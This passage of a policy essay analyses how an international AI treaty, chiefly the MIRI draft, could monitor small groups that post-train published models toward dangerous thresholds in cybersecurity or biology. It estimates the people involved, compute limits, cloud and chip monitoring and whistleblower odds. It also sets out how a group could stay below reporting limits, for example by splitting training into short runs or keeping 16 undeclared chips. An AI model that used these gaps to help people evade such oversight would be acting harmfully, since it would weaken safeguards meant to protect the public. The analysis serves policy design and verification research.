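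These lists cover all of model development, including post-training, so the 5,000 already include the companies' own specialists in fine-tuning and RL. If post-training alone can take a published model to a dangerous threshold, an agreement would also have to cover people outside the top companies, at universities, start-ups and other firms, or working on their own.

Scher and colleagues also count about a million employees of chip companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. A group that downloads a model and rents chips doesn't need help from these employees, so they matter little to this question.

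The evidence for the bottom group includes two counts. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and 4.8 million people have taken a well-known introductory course in machine learning. Many of these people could run a published model, but far fewer could improve one, and nobody seems to have counted those who could.

### How the remaining gap decides who counts

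A simple model, devised here for illustration and not taken from any published work, relates the covered population to the strength of open-weight models. It measures every model by the amount of pretraining compute that would give the same performance, as Davidson and colleagues do. T is the amount that corresponds to the capability threshold, and B is the amount that corresponds to the best open-weight model as its developer released it. Then

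remaining gap = T ÷ B

P is the largest gain, in the same units, that a small group could get from post-training and extra inference. If P is 10, the group can make a published model perform as if it had been pretrained with ten times as much compute.

| Remaining gap | Who could reach the threshold | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| more than P | people who can pretrain a better base model | 5,000 |
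| between 1 and P | those people, and anyone who can post-train a strong model | 5,000 plus an unknown number of outsiders |
| 1 or less | anyone who can run the model | millions |

Suppose the threshold is at 1,000 units, the best open-weight model is at 20, and P is 10. The gap is a factor of 50, so post-training can't close it, and inspectors can concentrate on the companies that pretrain. Then a developer publishes a model at 200 units. The gap falls to a factor of 5, and the agreement now has to cover everyone who can post-train such a model, although none of them has learned anything new. If a later release reaches 1,000 units, no further training is needed. These changes are hard to reverse because people keep copies of the weights.

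In practice the boundaries are less sharp, because P is larger for some groups than for others. An expert team might get a tenfold gain from a model that a newcomer could improve only twofold. As the gap shrinks, an agreement would have to cover the most skilled outsiders first. It would have to cover the others sooner if AI agents could do post-training.

P also varies between subjects and between base models. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training and longer thinking together was about 10, but OpenAI gained little from training gpt-oss further for cybersecurity, since the model had already had extensive RL. If P is close to 1 for most current models, the middle row of the table hardly matters, because the number of people an agreement would have to cover goes almost directly from thousands to millions when somebody publishes a strong enough model.

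Even if P is large, the middle group matters only temporarily. A tenfold gain is equivalent to about two years of falling training costs, and open-weight models also improve because their developers use more compute. If developers keep publishing stronger models, skilled outsiders would therefore reach a threshold at most about two years before anyone could reach it by simply downloading a model. Monitoring those outsiders could protect the world only during that period.

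Under the model, the number of people an agreement would have to cover depends on the danger. Superintelligence is far beyond any open-weight model, so a treaty that aims only to prevent it could reasonably focus on the thousands of people who can advance the frontier. For cybersecurity, the best open-weight models are probably already near the level at which OpenAI applies its High safeguards. An agreement would then have to cover almost anyone who can use such a model, including people who pay a hosting company to run it, and interviews with researchers would do little to help. Open-weight models are further from the Critical level in cybersecurity, and their distance from the High level in biology is uncertain. For these two thresholds, the number of people who can post-train a strong model may matter a great deal.

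### Counting the people in the middle

One starting point is the figure of 70,000 conference attendees, but newer figures are higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts attendance at 16 AI conferences in 2025 at 101,120, including 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest. This total counts people once for each conference they attended, and it includes online attendance and two large robotics conferences. If people attended 1.4 of these conferences on average, that would be about 72,000 people, close to the older estimate.

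Many capable people never go to a conference. Stanford HAI also uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies AI authors and inventors by their research, datasets and models. Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Its figures for 21 countries add up to about 523,000, but leave out China. If China has as many as the United States, the total is about 740,000.

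Job data give a similar figure for the United States alone. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimate in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that about 519,000 people in the country had jobs developing AI systems in March 2026. The center previously used a definition based on occupation alone, which would give nearly 28 million, 54 times as many.

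To get the lower number, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to recognise job advertisements for work that contributes directly to building AI systems. It classed 94 per cent of advertisements for machine learning engineers as AI development, but only 52 per cent of those for data scientists. They then assumed that the same shares apply to people already employed in each occupation, so they counted 52 per cent of working data scientists. Nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI jobs.

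This is still a much wider group than people who could post-train a strong language model. It includes engineers who prepare a company's data, programmers who build applications around a finished model, and some project managers. The largest worldwide count, in *Talent In Talent Out* by the European think tank interface, is also too broad. It draws on data about the movements of over 1.6 million technical AI professionals.

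The number of public AI projects falls quickly when the standard for counting them rises. Stanford HAI counts about 5.6 million on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Only 206,880, fewer than 4 per cent, have at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. One person can have many projects, so these aren't counts of people, but most of the activity is evidently personal or experimental.

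### From AI workers to people who could do the job

Only some of the people in these broad counts could do the work of a post-training project. The scarcest skill it needs is probably RL on large language models, which most AI researchers have never done, since many work on images, robots or medical data. Stanford HAI counted roughly 258,000 AI publications for 2024, of which about 34,000 (13 per cent) concerned generative AI. That category includes image generators and probably many studies that only use a finished model. On the other hand, someone who has trained other kinds of model could learn from published recipes. It is therefore plausible that a tenth of AI researchers could do the work, but this is a guess that no survey supports.

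A project also needs chips. The published projects suggest a budget of a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars, which most researchers don't control. But anyone with the money can rent chips today, so the need for chips excludes fewer people now than it would under a treaty that tracked chips.

Data and subject knowledge are a bigger obstacle in biology than in hacking, where a group can reuse public exercises. But people who know both AI and biology are not rare. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialities in Zeki's data, though little of that work is likely to involve dangerous pathogens.

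Multiplying these shares can give too low a number. Suppose 10 per cent of researchers have the RL skill and 10 per cent have enough chips. If the two are unrelated, only 1 per cent have both. But the people who know how to run large RL projects often learned at places with many chips, so the true share could be close to 10 per cent.

A team can also combine people who each lack something the project needs. One member might know RL, another might have the money, and a third might understand the subject. A researcher without chips can therefore be essential to a project, and inspectors who left that person off their list might miss the project.

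This could also help inspectors. If every project needs at least one person from a small profession, inspectors can watch that profession and ignore the rest. For example, if no group could train a dangerous biology model without a virologist, a list of virologists might be more useful than a much longer list of AI engineers. This approach probably wouldn't work for hacking, because so many programmers have the necessary knowledge.

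### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The three cases in the table apply the model's middle row, where post-training can close the gap but a plain download can't. All the percentages are assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 70,000 conference attendees | 740,000 AI authors and inventors | 1.6 million technical AI professionals |
| Share who could post-train a strong model | 10% | 10% | 50% |
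| **People with the skill** | **7,000** | **74,000** | **800,000** |
| Share of those who could get enough chips | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those who could get the data and subject knowledge | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **People who have everything** | **420** | **18,500** | **512,000** |
| Covered population, counting only people who have everything | 5,420 | 23,500 | 517,000 |
| Covered population, counting everyone with the skill | 12,000 | 79,000 | 805,000 |
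| Increase over 5,000 | 1.1 to 2.4 times | 5 to 16 times | 100 to 160 times |

The last three rows add the 5,000 company staff. Some of them are also in the starting groups, so the totals count them twice. The double counting makes little difference except in the low case, where company staff could make up most of the 7,000 people with the skill.

In the low case, the dangerous capability is in a subject such as biology, and reaching the threshold takes a long RL run on one of the largest open-weight models. Few people outside the companies have the experience to do this, and most of them lack the chips or the specialist data. The treaty's premise is then fairly sound, because inspectors who know the company staff already know a large share of the people it would have to cover.

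The middle case fits a subject such as hacking. Its result agrees with Scher's rough estimate that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. The agreement is partly coincidence, because Scher's figure is for advancing the frontier and this one is for finishing a published model.

The high case assumes that agents and rented training services do most of the engineering, so that half of all AI professionals could run a project. Agents have so far done this only on small models, so the high case describes where things may be heading better than it describes 2026.

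The share with the skill is the most important uncertainty. If it were 50 per cent in the middle case instead of 10, the number of people with everything needed would rise from 18,500 to 92,500. The other shares matter only if inspectors can tell who falls into them. An inspector can find out from a person's publications and jobs whether they have worked on RL, but will often not know whether a friend has offered them money or data. Unless the treaty also tracks chips well, the number of people with the skill is the better guide to how many it would have to cover. In the middle case, that is about 79,000 people, 16 times the number at the top companies.

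### What a longer list would require

An increase of this size would be expensive but might be manageable. If inspectors interviewed everyone on the list once a year, and one team could handle 200 people a year, including preparation and follow-up, 5,000 people would require 25 teams and 79,000 would require about 400. The high case would require about 4,000 teams, and interviewing the 8 million users of Hugging Face would require 40,000.

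The additional people would also be harder to reach. All six lists behind the figure of 5,000 come from companies based in the United States or China, the two countries that would conduct the interviews under the draft. But 58 per cent of the 523,000 authors and inventors that Zeki found outside China are also outside the United States, so inspectors would need cooperation from countries such as India, Germany and Britain.

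Many of the additional people would be in universities. About 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024 came from academia, according to Stanford HAI. An inspectorate can put a few auditors in each large company, but not in every computer science department. Academics also change subjects, take on students and work with people elsewhere, so a list of those covered would soon be out of date.

A longer list would do more harm if a government abused it. Scher warns that some ways of monitoring research could enable political repression or suppress legitimate work. Most people on a list of 5,000 would be well-paid employees of companies with lawyers, while a list of 79,000 would include many students and junior researchers who have never worked on anything dangerous.

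### Would most of these people matter?

Skilled people without chips can do little harm, so there is good reason to treat the larger estimates with caution. In the middle case, if a treaty cut the share of skilled people who could get enough chips from 50 to 5 per cent, only 1,850 outsiders would have everything they needed. Small projects would still be possible, because the draft's limits apply only to clusters larger than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s could repeat the training of NousCoder-14B in about four weeks, but would need more than five years to repeat the work behind INTELLECT-3.

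Most capable people also don't want to build a dangerous model, and a ban would discourage many of the rest. Scher guesses that if frontier AI research became illegal, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. If the number of people fell proportionally, between 740 and 7,400 of the 74,000 skilled outsiders in the middle case would carry on with forbidden work. Most of them would probably be motivated by money, curiosity or principle, and very few would want to hurt anyone.

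This reduces the danger but doesn't shorten the list, because inspectors don't know in advance who has bad intentions. A long list of mostly innocent people also makes each warning sign less informative. If 20 people on a list of 5,000 were breaking the rules, and interviews raised suspicion about 80 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of everyone else, inspectors would suspect 16 violators and about 100 innocent people. Roughly one suspect in seven would be guilty. If the same 20 violators were on a list of 79,000, inspectors would suspect the same 16 and about 1,580 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred would be guilty.

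Inspectors could clear many innocent people by checking where they work or talking to them again. But the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors could not visit every suspect's workplace. Better lie detection would help, and Scher suggests research into it. He also notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

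### Hidden government projects

A government that wanted to break the treaty could choose people who aren't on any list. Researchers who disappear from their jobs attract attention only if inspectors already knew of them, and a government can train engineers who have never published a paper or worked for an AI company. It could also pay for chips and protect the project from its own police. Scher names secret state projects as one of three main threats, along with established AI companies and rogue researchers.

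This objection is weaker for projects that would advance the frontier. A government that wanted superintelligence would probably still need some of the few people who know how to improve on existing models, and newly trained engineers could not easily replace them. A project that aims at a fixed, lower threshold can follow published methods, so a team of 20 capable newcomers might be enough. In that case, even a complete list of known researchers gives other countries little assurance.

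Interviews would not help much either, because a home state running the secret project could also oversee the interviews, which would discourage honesty. Other countries would have to rely more on their intelligence services and on whistleblowers.

### More people, more whistleblowers?

Having a larger number of capable people helps with this last problem when a project has to recruit. A group that lacks an RL specialist, for example, must approach people, and any of them might report the violation to the authorities. Scher also suggests sting operations to catch researchers who are willing to join a secret project. The chance of meeting an undercover officer would make recruitment riskier.

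But once a project has begun, its secrecy depends on the number of people who know about it. Suppose that each insider has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With n insiders, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of a report is about 23 per cent for a team of five and 72 per cent for a team of 25. For a frontier project with 500 people, a report is practically certain. A larger pool of skilled people doesn't change these figures. It may even reduce the chance of a report, because a group can more easily find all the skills it needs among people who already trust one another.

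Rewards and protection could raise each insider's 5 per cent chance of reporting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher regards this as a direct model for AI. If each insider's chance of reporting rose to 20 per cent, a team of five would face a 67 per cent chance of exposure each year. Unlike interviews, rewards don't cost more as the list grows, since governments pay only people who provide useful evidence.

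The draft by Scher and colleagues also protects outsiders who come across a violation, including suppliers, contractors and relatives of the person who reports it. For a small post-training project, these outsiders might include a chip rental company or an experienced friend who gave advice. They could be more useful to inspectors than tens of thousands of researchers who know nothing about the project.

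AI agents weaken this source of information too, because a group that can give work to an agent needs to recruit fewer people and has fewer who might talk. Scher expects that once AI systems can do AI research, a secret project will need computing power but no human experts. Even a complete list of researchers would then miss such a project.

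## What can an agreement do about post-training and inference, besides watching people?

Even if inspectors can't list everyone who could finish a dangerous model, an agreement can try to control the strong base models, chips and good methods that such a project needs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes some of these controls. But they wrote it to prevent superintelligence, and it fits a lower, fixed threshold less well.

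### What the draft forbids and permits

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Developers have to report runs above 10²² and get approval before they start. Anyone with a set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors can check how it is used. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about a million dollars, so the ban applies to runs far smaller than those used to train today's frontier models.

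To get a run approved, a developer must provide its training code, a FLOP estimate and supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing at the site, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors can't tell from the FLOP what a model is learning, but if they read the training data they might notice, for example, that it is mostly about pathogens. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, so inspectors wouldn't see their data.

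People could keep using models from before the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and nobody can recall the copies. Preventing large changes to these models is more realistic, because such changes take many chips. The draft therefore permits modest post-training, up to a tenth of the training limit for new models. It also counts any further training of an older model as post-training, so a group can't avoid the lower limit by calling its work pretraining.

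Other proposals pay less attention to this route. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical limits on computing, and only the MIRI draft has a FLOP limit for post-training. Another, *A Narrow Path*, would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, however little computing they use. That could cover a dangerous fine-tuning run too small to exceed a FLOP limit. However, someone has to test the modified model to know that it has become more capable, and a secret group won't submit it for testing. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but points out that developers learn what a model can do only after training it.

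### What can a group do with sixteen chips?

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without declaring them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly such a cluster could reach the draft's limits if it used 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, so the cluster does

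16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, it reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The post-training limit of 10²³ is ten times the first amount, which gives

10 × 7.3 days = 73 days

The safety margin for post-training is therefore much smaller than for pretraining. MIRI describes a two-year run as longer than any before it and thinks inspectors might detect it. But a group could reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, on hardware it is legally allowed to keep at home. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of this size.

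Seventy-three days is close to the fastest possible time. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would need 146 days. RL uses chips less efficiently, and at 20 per cent of top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster would take about a year to reach 10²³ FLOP. The table uses that slower speed to compare some published projects with the draft's limits.

| Training | Approximate FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft |
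|---|---|---|---|
| s1, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 26 minutes | no report |
| One PostTrainBench run by an AI agent | up to 7 × 10¹⁸ | under 40 minutes | no report |
| NousCoder-14B | 8 × 10²¹ | 4 weeks | no report, but close to the limit |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 together | 10²³ | about a year | approval needed, and close to the ban |
| A run using $1 million of chip time | 4 × 10²³ | 3.6 years | banned |
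| INTELLECT-3, including experiments | 5 × 10²³ | over 5 years | banned if it all counts as one run |

The ban would stop large RL projects but not small ones. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP is about 2 per cent of the compute originally used to train gpt-oss-120b, and many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed took less than 1 per cent of a model's training compute. The limit matters more when a developer has already made the improvements that take little compute. For instance, OpenAI gained little in cybersecurity from further training of gpt-oss, and a group that wanted more might need a run large enough to break the ban.

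The draft's definition of a training run also doesn't specify whether compute from successive runs on the same model counts toward a single total. If it doesn't, a group could train for seven days, save the result and start again, reaching 10²³ FLOP in ten runs without reporting any of them. Negotiators could close this gap by limiting the total, but inspectors would still have to detect the runs.

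MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to create superintelligence with the methods that exist before the agreement. For a fixed capability level below superintelligence, the gamble is that no published model could reach it with another 10²³ FLOP. That may already be false in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight models are probably near OpenAI's High level.

### How the draft treats inference

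The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that leaves a model's weights unchanged, such as prompting. Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and scaffolds therefore remain legal, with no limit on tokens.

An agreement might restrict research on post-training and inference even where it allows their use. The article on restricted research lists better training methods, distributed training and better chips. Scher and colleagues add in their notes that progress in inference algorithms also has to stop. Under that rule, someone could legally run Land's published puzzle-solving system but might break the treaty by developing a better one. A final treaty would have to settle whether inference research is restricted, since the article's list doesn't include it.

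One proposed way to monitor chips depends on inference being allowed. Large-scale training links thousands of chips through very fast connections, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficient inference takes dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips. If inspectors slowed the connections between groups of that size, the owner could still run a chatbot but could not easily train a large model.

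RL weakens this distinction because it uses inference to generate attempts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, while most hardware controls are still designed for training.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI system than to check that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they didn't think running existing systems could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgment was about AI research, and a model could be useful for hacking or biology well before it could contribute that much to AI research.

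The 16-chip limit would hardly restrict such use. Sixteen H100s working at 5 per cent of their 16-bit speed could generate 100 million tokens from gpt-oss-120b in about 20 minutes, if they ran many attempts at once. Kimi K3's weights don't fit in the memory of 16 H100s, but they fit easily in the memory of 16 H200s. The draft treats the two clusters alike because it measures a cluster by its arithmetic speed, which is the same for both chips.

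### What existing law counts

Existing laws also have to define when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original did. Its duties then cover only the modification.

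A third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11 times the MIRI draft's limit. The training that turned V3 into R1 took about 3 per cent of the original compute, so an outside company that did the same work would not have become a provider.

A test based on a share of the original training compute also becomes looser as base models grow. Someone who modifies a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP can use up to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ if the original training used ten times as much compute. A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities would need to become stricter as base models improve, because a stronger base model takes less further training to reach a fixed capability threshold.

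California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any fine-tuning, RL or other material modification the developer makes afterwards. This prevents a company from staying under the limit by splitting its training into stages, which the MIRI draft might allow. However, the law covers developers that have used, or plan to use, that much computing themselves, and a group that adds 10²³ FLOP to a published model has used only a thousandth of the threshold.

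The European and Californian rules make large, law-abiding companies document their models and plan for risks. Neither was meant to find a secret project, and a small group could do nearly everything in the table without reaching either limit.

### Keeping stronger weights private

Few developers can publish a strong model, so limiting publication requires far fewer inspectors than monitoring everyone who might download one. Limiting publication also stops the remaining gap from shrinking.

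The MIRI draft indirectly limits the release of stronger open-weight models, because it would stop anyone from training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP. But companies already hold closed models that are much stronger than the open ones, and MIRI's summary of the draft's fifteen articles includes no ban on publishing their weights. If one of those companies released a model that OpenAI would class as Critical in cybersecurity, the training limits would no longer keep others from reaching that threshold.

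An agreement could require developers to test a model before publishing it by training it and building scaffolds for it the way an adversary would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Goemans and colleagues suggest that such tests estimate what a person or group with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A model would have to stay well below the threshold, since people will find better methods after its release. Goemans and colleagues also recommend retesting models as new techniques appear. For an open-weight model, a bad result on a later test would come too late to prevent release, but it would warn defenders.

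Limits on release can't remove the copies people already have, and they don't protect closed models from theft. They would also depend on China, since most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The draft gives China and the United States joint control of the agreement, which would make such limits easier to adopt than if the United States proposed them alone.

There are strong reasons to publish weights. Researchers outside the large companies need them to study how models work and how safeguards fail, and the tests of filtered training data and removed refusals both used open models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an outside company. Before publishing a security fix, a software developer can use one to find out how easily attackers could exploit the fix.

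Secrecy also has political drawbacks. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on their prices and decisions, and on the governments that regulate them. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can itself centralise information and power if nobody restrains it.

But most of these benefits don't require every model to be open. Hospitals can use models well below a dangerous threshold, and researchers can study many kinds of safeguards on them. A limit that applied only to models near a threshold would preserve much of the value of openness. It would hinder cybersecurity, where defenders also want the most capable models, more than biology, where few users need help with dangerous pathogens.

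### Finding small clusters and watching rented ones

Inspectors with enough information about chips could limit what people do with the weights they already have. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide this work into tracking new chips, checking chips in monitored facilities and finding hidden ones. They expect tracking to remain workable because a handful of companies make the essential parts, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous projects come to need less computing.

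A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that would look odd on a building of its size. At 1,000, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the chips and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

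By the same ratio, 16 H100s use about 16 kilowatts. Satellites would not detect them, and an electricity company would have little reason to notice them.

Sales records help more, but they don't account for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for about 60,000 clusters of 16. The hidden stock should shrink, since AI chips typically last only a few years and inspectors would track their replacements.

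Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips, partly because checking smaller ones would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also require more precise measurement, because a small project's computing could fall within the margin of error of a sensor that estimates a data centre's computing from its power use.

They see more promise in security features on the chips and in devices that record traffic between them. These might show that a powerful model stays contained, with its weights encrypted so that only approved chips can run it. That could protect closed models but would not restrict the use of weights that people have already downloaded unencrypted.

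Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also covers *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford. The report includes inspectors, chip registries and whistleblower protection, but sets no computing threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the existing studies don't assess the scale at which their measures stop working. The studies therefore give little reason to expect that inspectors could find a post-training project on a few dozen hidden chips.

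Many small groups would rent chips from cloud companies, which can observe their customers. Goemans and colleagues discuss three ways to do this: checking who the customers are, scanning selected activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual computing patterns.

Each method has a weakness. Critics argue that identity checks conflict with privacy law. A customer who rents the bare hardware can hide the content of its work from the provider. Dangerous use may not take enough computing to look unusual. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. For example, if a customer's activity triggered a warning about pathogens and its computing use also jumped, the provider could inspect a few records.

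Better proof of what a chip has run would also help. *Beyond Training* notes that cloud companies already have hardware that can produce such proofs but don't offer them through the services that run AI models. It suggests that engineers could fix this fairly soon.

Koopmanschap and Barten found identity checks for cloud customers in only two of the eight proposals, and the MIRI draft isn't one of them. Adding these checks would probably be much easier than searching for hidden clusters. They would make large post-training projects harder to conceal, though a group could still avoid them by buying 16 chips.

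### Restricting research

The draft's research ban would slow the spread of better methods for post-training and inference. It covers funding, teaching and publishing banned research as well as doing it. This could affect small groups more than large ones, because small groups depend heavily on published methods. Even if some research continued in secret, small groups would no longer have free access to the results.

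The ban can't withdraw what is already public, including Khatri and colleagues' RL recipe, Prime Intellect's training software and Land's code.

The draft also permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence. A project to make a model better at one dangerous area of biology could fit that description. The treaty's research ban might therefore not cover it, though national laws against biological weapons might still apply. Extending the ban to dangerous specialities would mean defining them precisely enough that ordinary medical researchers could keep working.

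### Rules for companies, agents and society

Goemans and colleagues propose several further layers of governance to supplement tests of the model itself. They don't claim that all of these layers would work immediately.

| Approach | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| System governance: duties for companies that build powerful products on other developers' models | a coding tool much more capable than its base model | private scaffolds, and some products among a very large number |
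| Entity governance: rules for how an organisation manages risk, possibly with licences | careless companies, and tests that nobody was responsible for | open-weight models and informal groups |
| Agent governance: identity, access limits and rules for communication between AI agents | agents that use services which enforce those rules | agents that a group runs on its own chips |
| Cloud governance: monitoring of rented computing | suspicious customers and unusual use | privately owned chips, and misuse that looks normal |
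| Societal resilience: making attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from | some attacks by anyone, whatever model they used | attacks for which no good defence exists |

The first two approaches suit companies that regulators can find and penalise. Cursor could test its own programming model, for instance, but five friends with a downloaded model would ignore a requirement to test it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that company rules work poorly for open-weight models, and that licences may protect established companies from competition.

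Resilience is the only approach in the table that doesn't require anyone to find the group. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a model's advice is less useful to someone who can't get the materials. Software companies can get security fixes to users faster, so attackers have less time to exploit the flaws.

Baker and colleagues think such defences will eventually be necessary, because computing keeps getting cheaper and no agreement can permanently keep a fixed capability out of reach. They think verification should delay the spread of new capabilities while defenders prepare. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers, and they expect attackers to have the advantage in cybersecurity until defenders can secure important systems.

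This disagreement matters more for superintelligence than for the thresholds that a small group might reach. If published models can already cross a threshold, better defences may be the only remaining way to greatly reduce the danger. If they can't yet, limits on weights and chips delay this, and the delay helps most if governments use it to build defences.

### What is left for interviews and whistleblowers

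If an agreement also controls weights and chips, inspectors can concentrate on the people who handle them. These include staff who could copy or publish a closed model, people who sell and install AI chips, and employees of cloud and training services. Most of them work for organisations that inspectors can identify, which makes them easier to cover than everyone who knows how to post-train a model.

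Their evidence could reveal what sensors miss. A technician might know about a room of undeclared chips, and a developer might know that a company gave inspectors a false description of a training run. The draft also lets governments interview data-centre technicians when searching for existing chips.

Small groups with a published model remain the hard case. Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblowers would work reliably against small-scale use of a frontier model, because so few people need to know about it. A short project also gives those people less time to report it. Suppose again that each member of a five-person team has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. For a project that lasts t years, the chance of at least one report is

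1 − 0.95^(5 × t)

A two-year pretraining run on 16 chips would have about a 40 per cent chance of exposure, compared with about 5 per cent for a 73-day post-training run. Even if rewards raised each person's yearly chance of exposing a run to 20 per cent, the post-training run would have only a 20 per cent chance of exposure.

Inspectors would also have to act on a report quickly. Under the draft, a country must admit them within 24 hours of a formal request, but the United States and China must both approve the request first. If approval takes longer than the rest of the training run, the group can finish training and copy the weights elsewhere before inspectors arrive.
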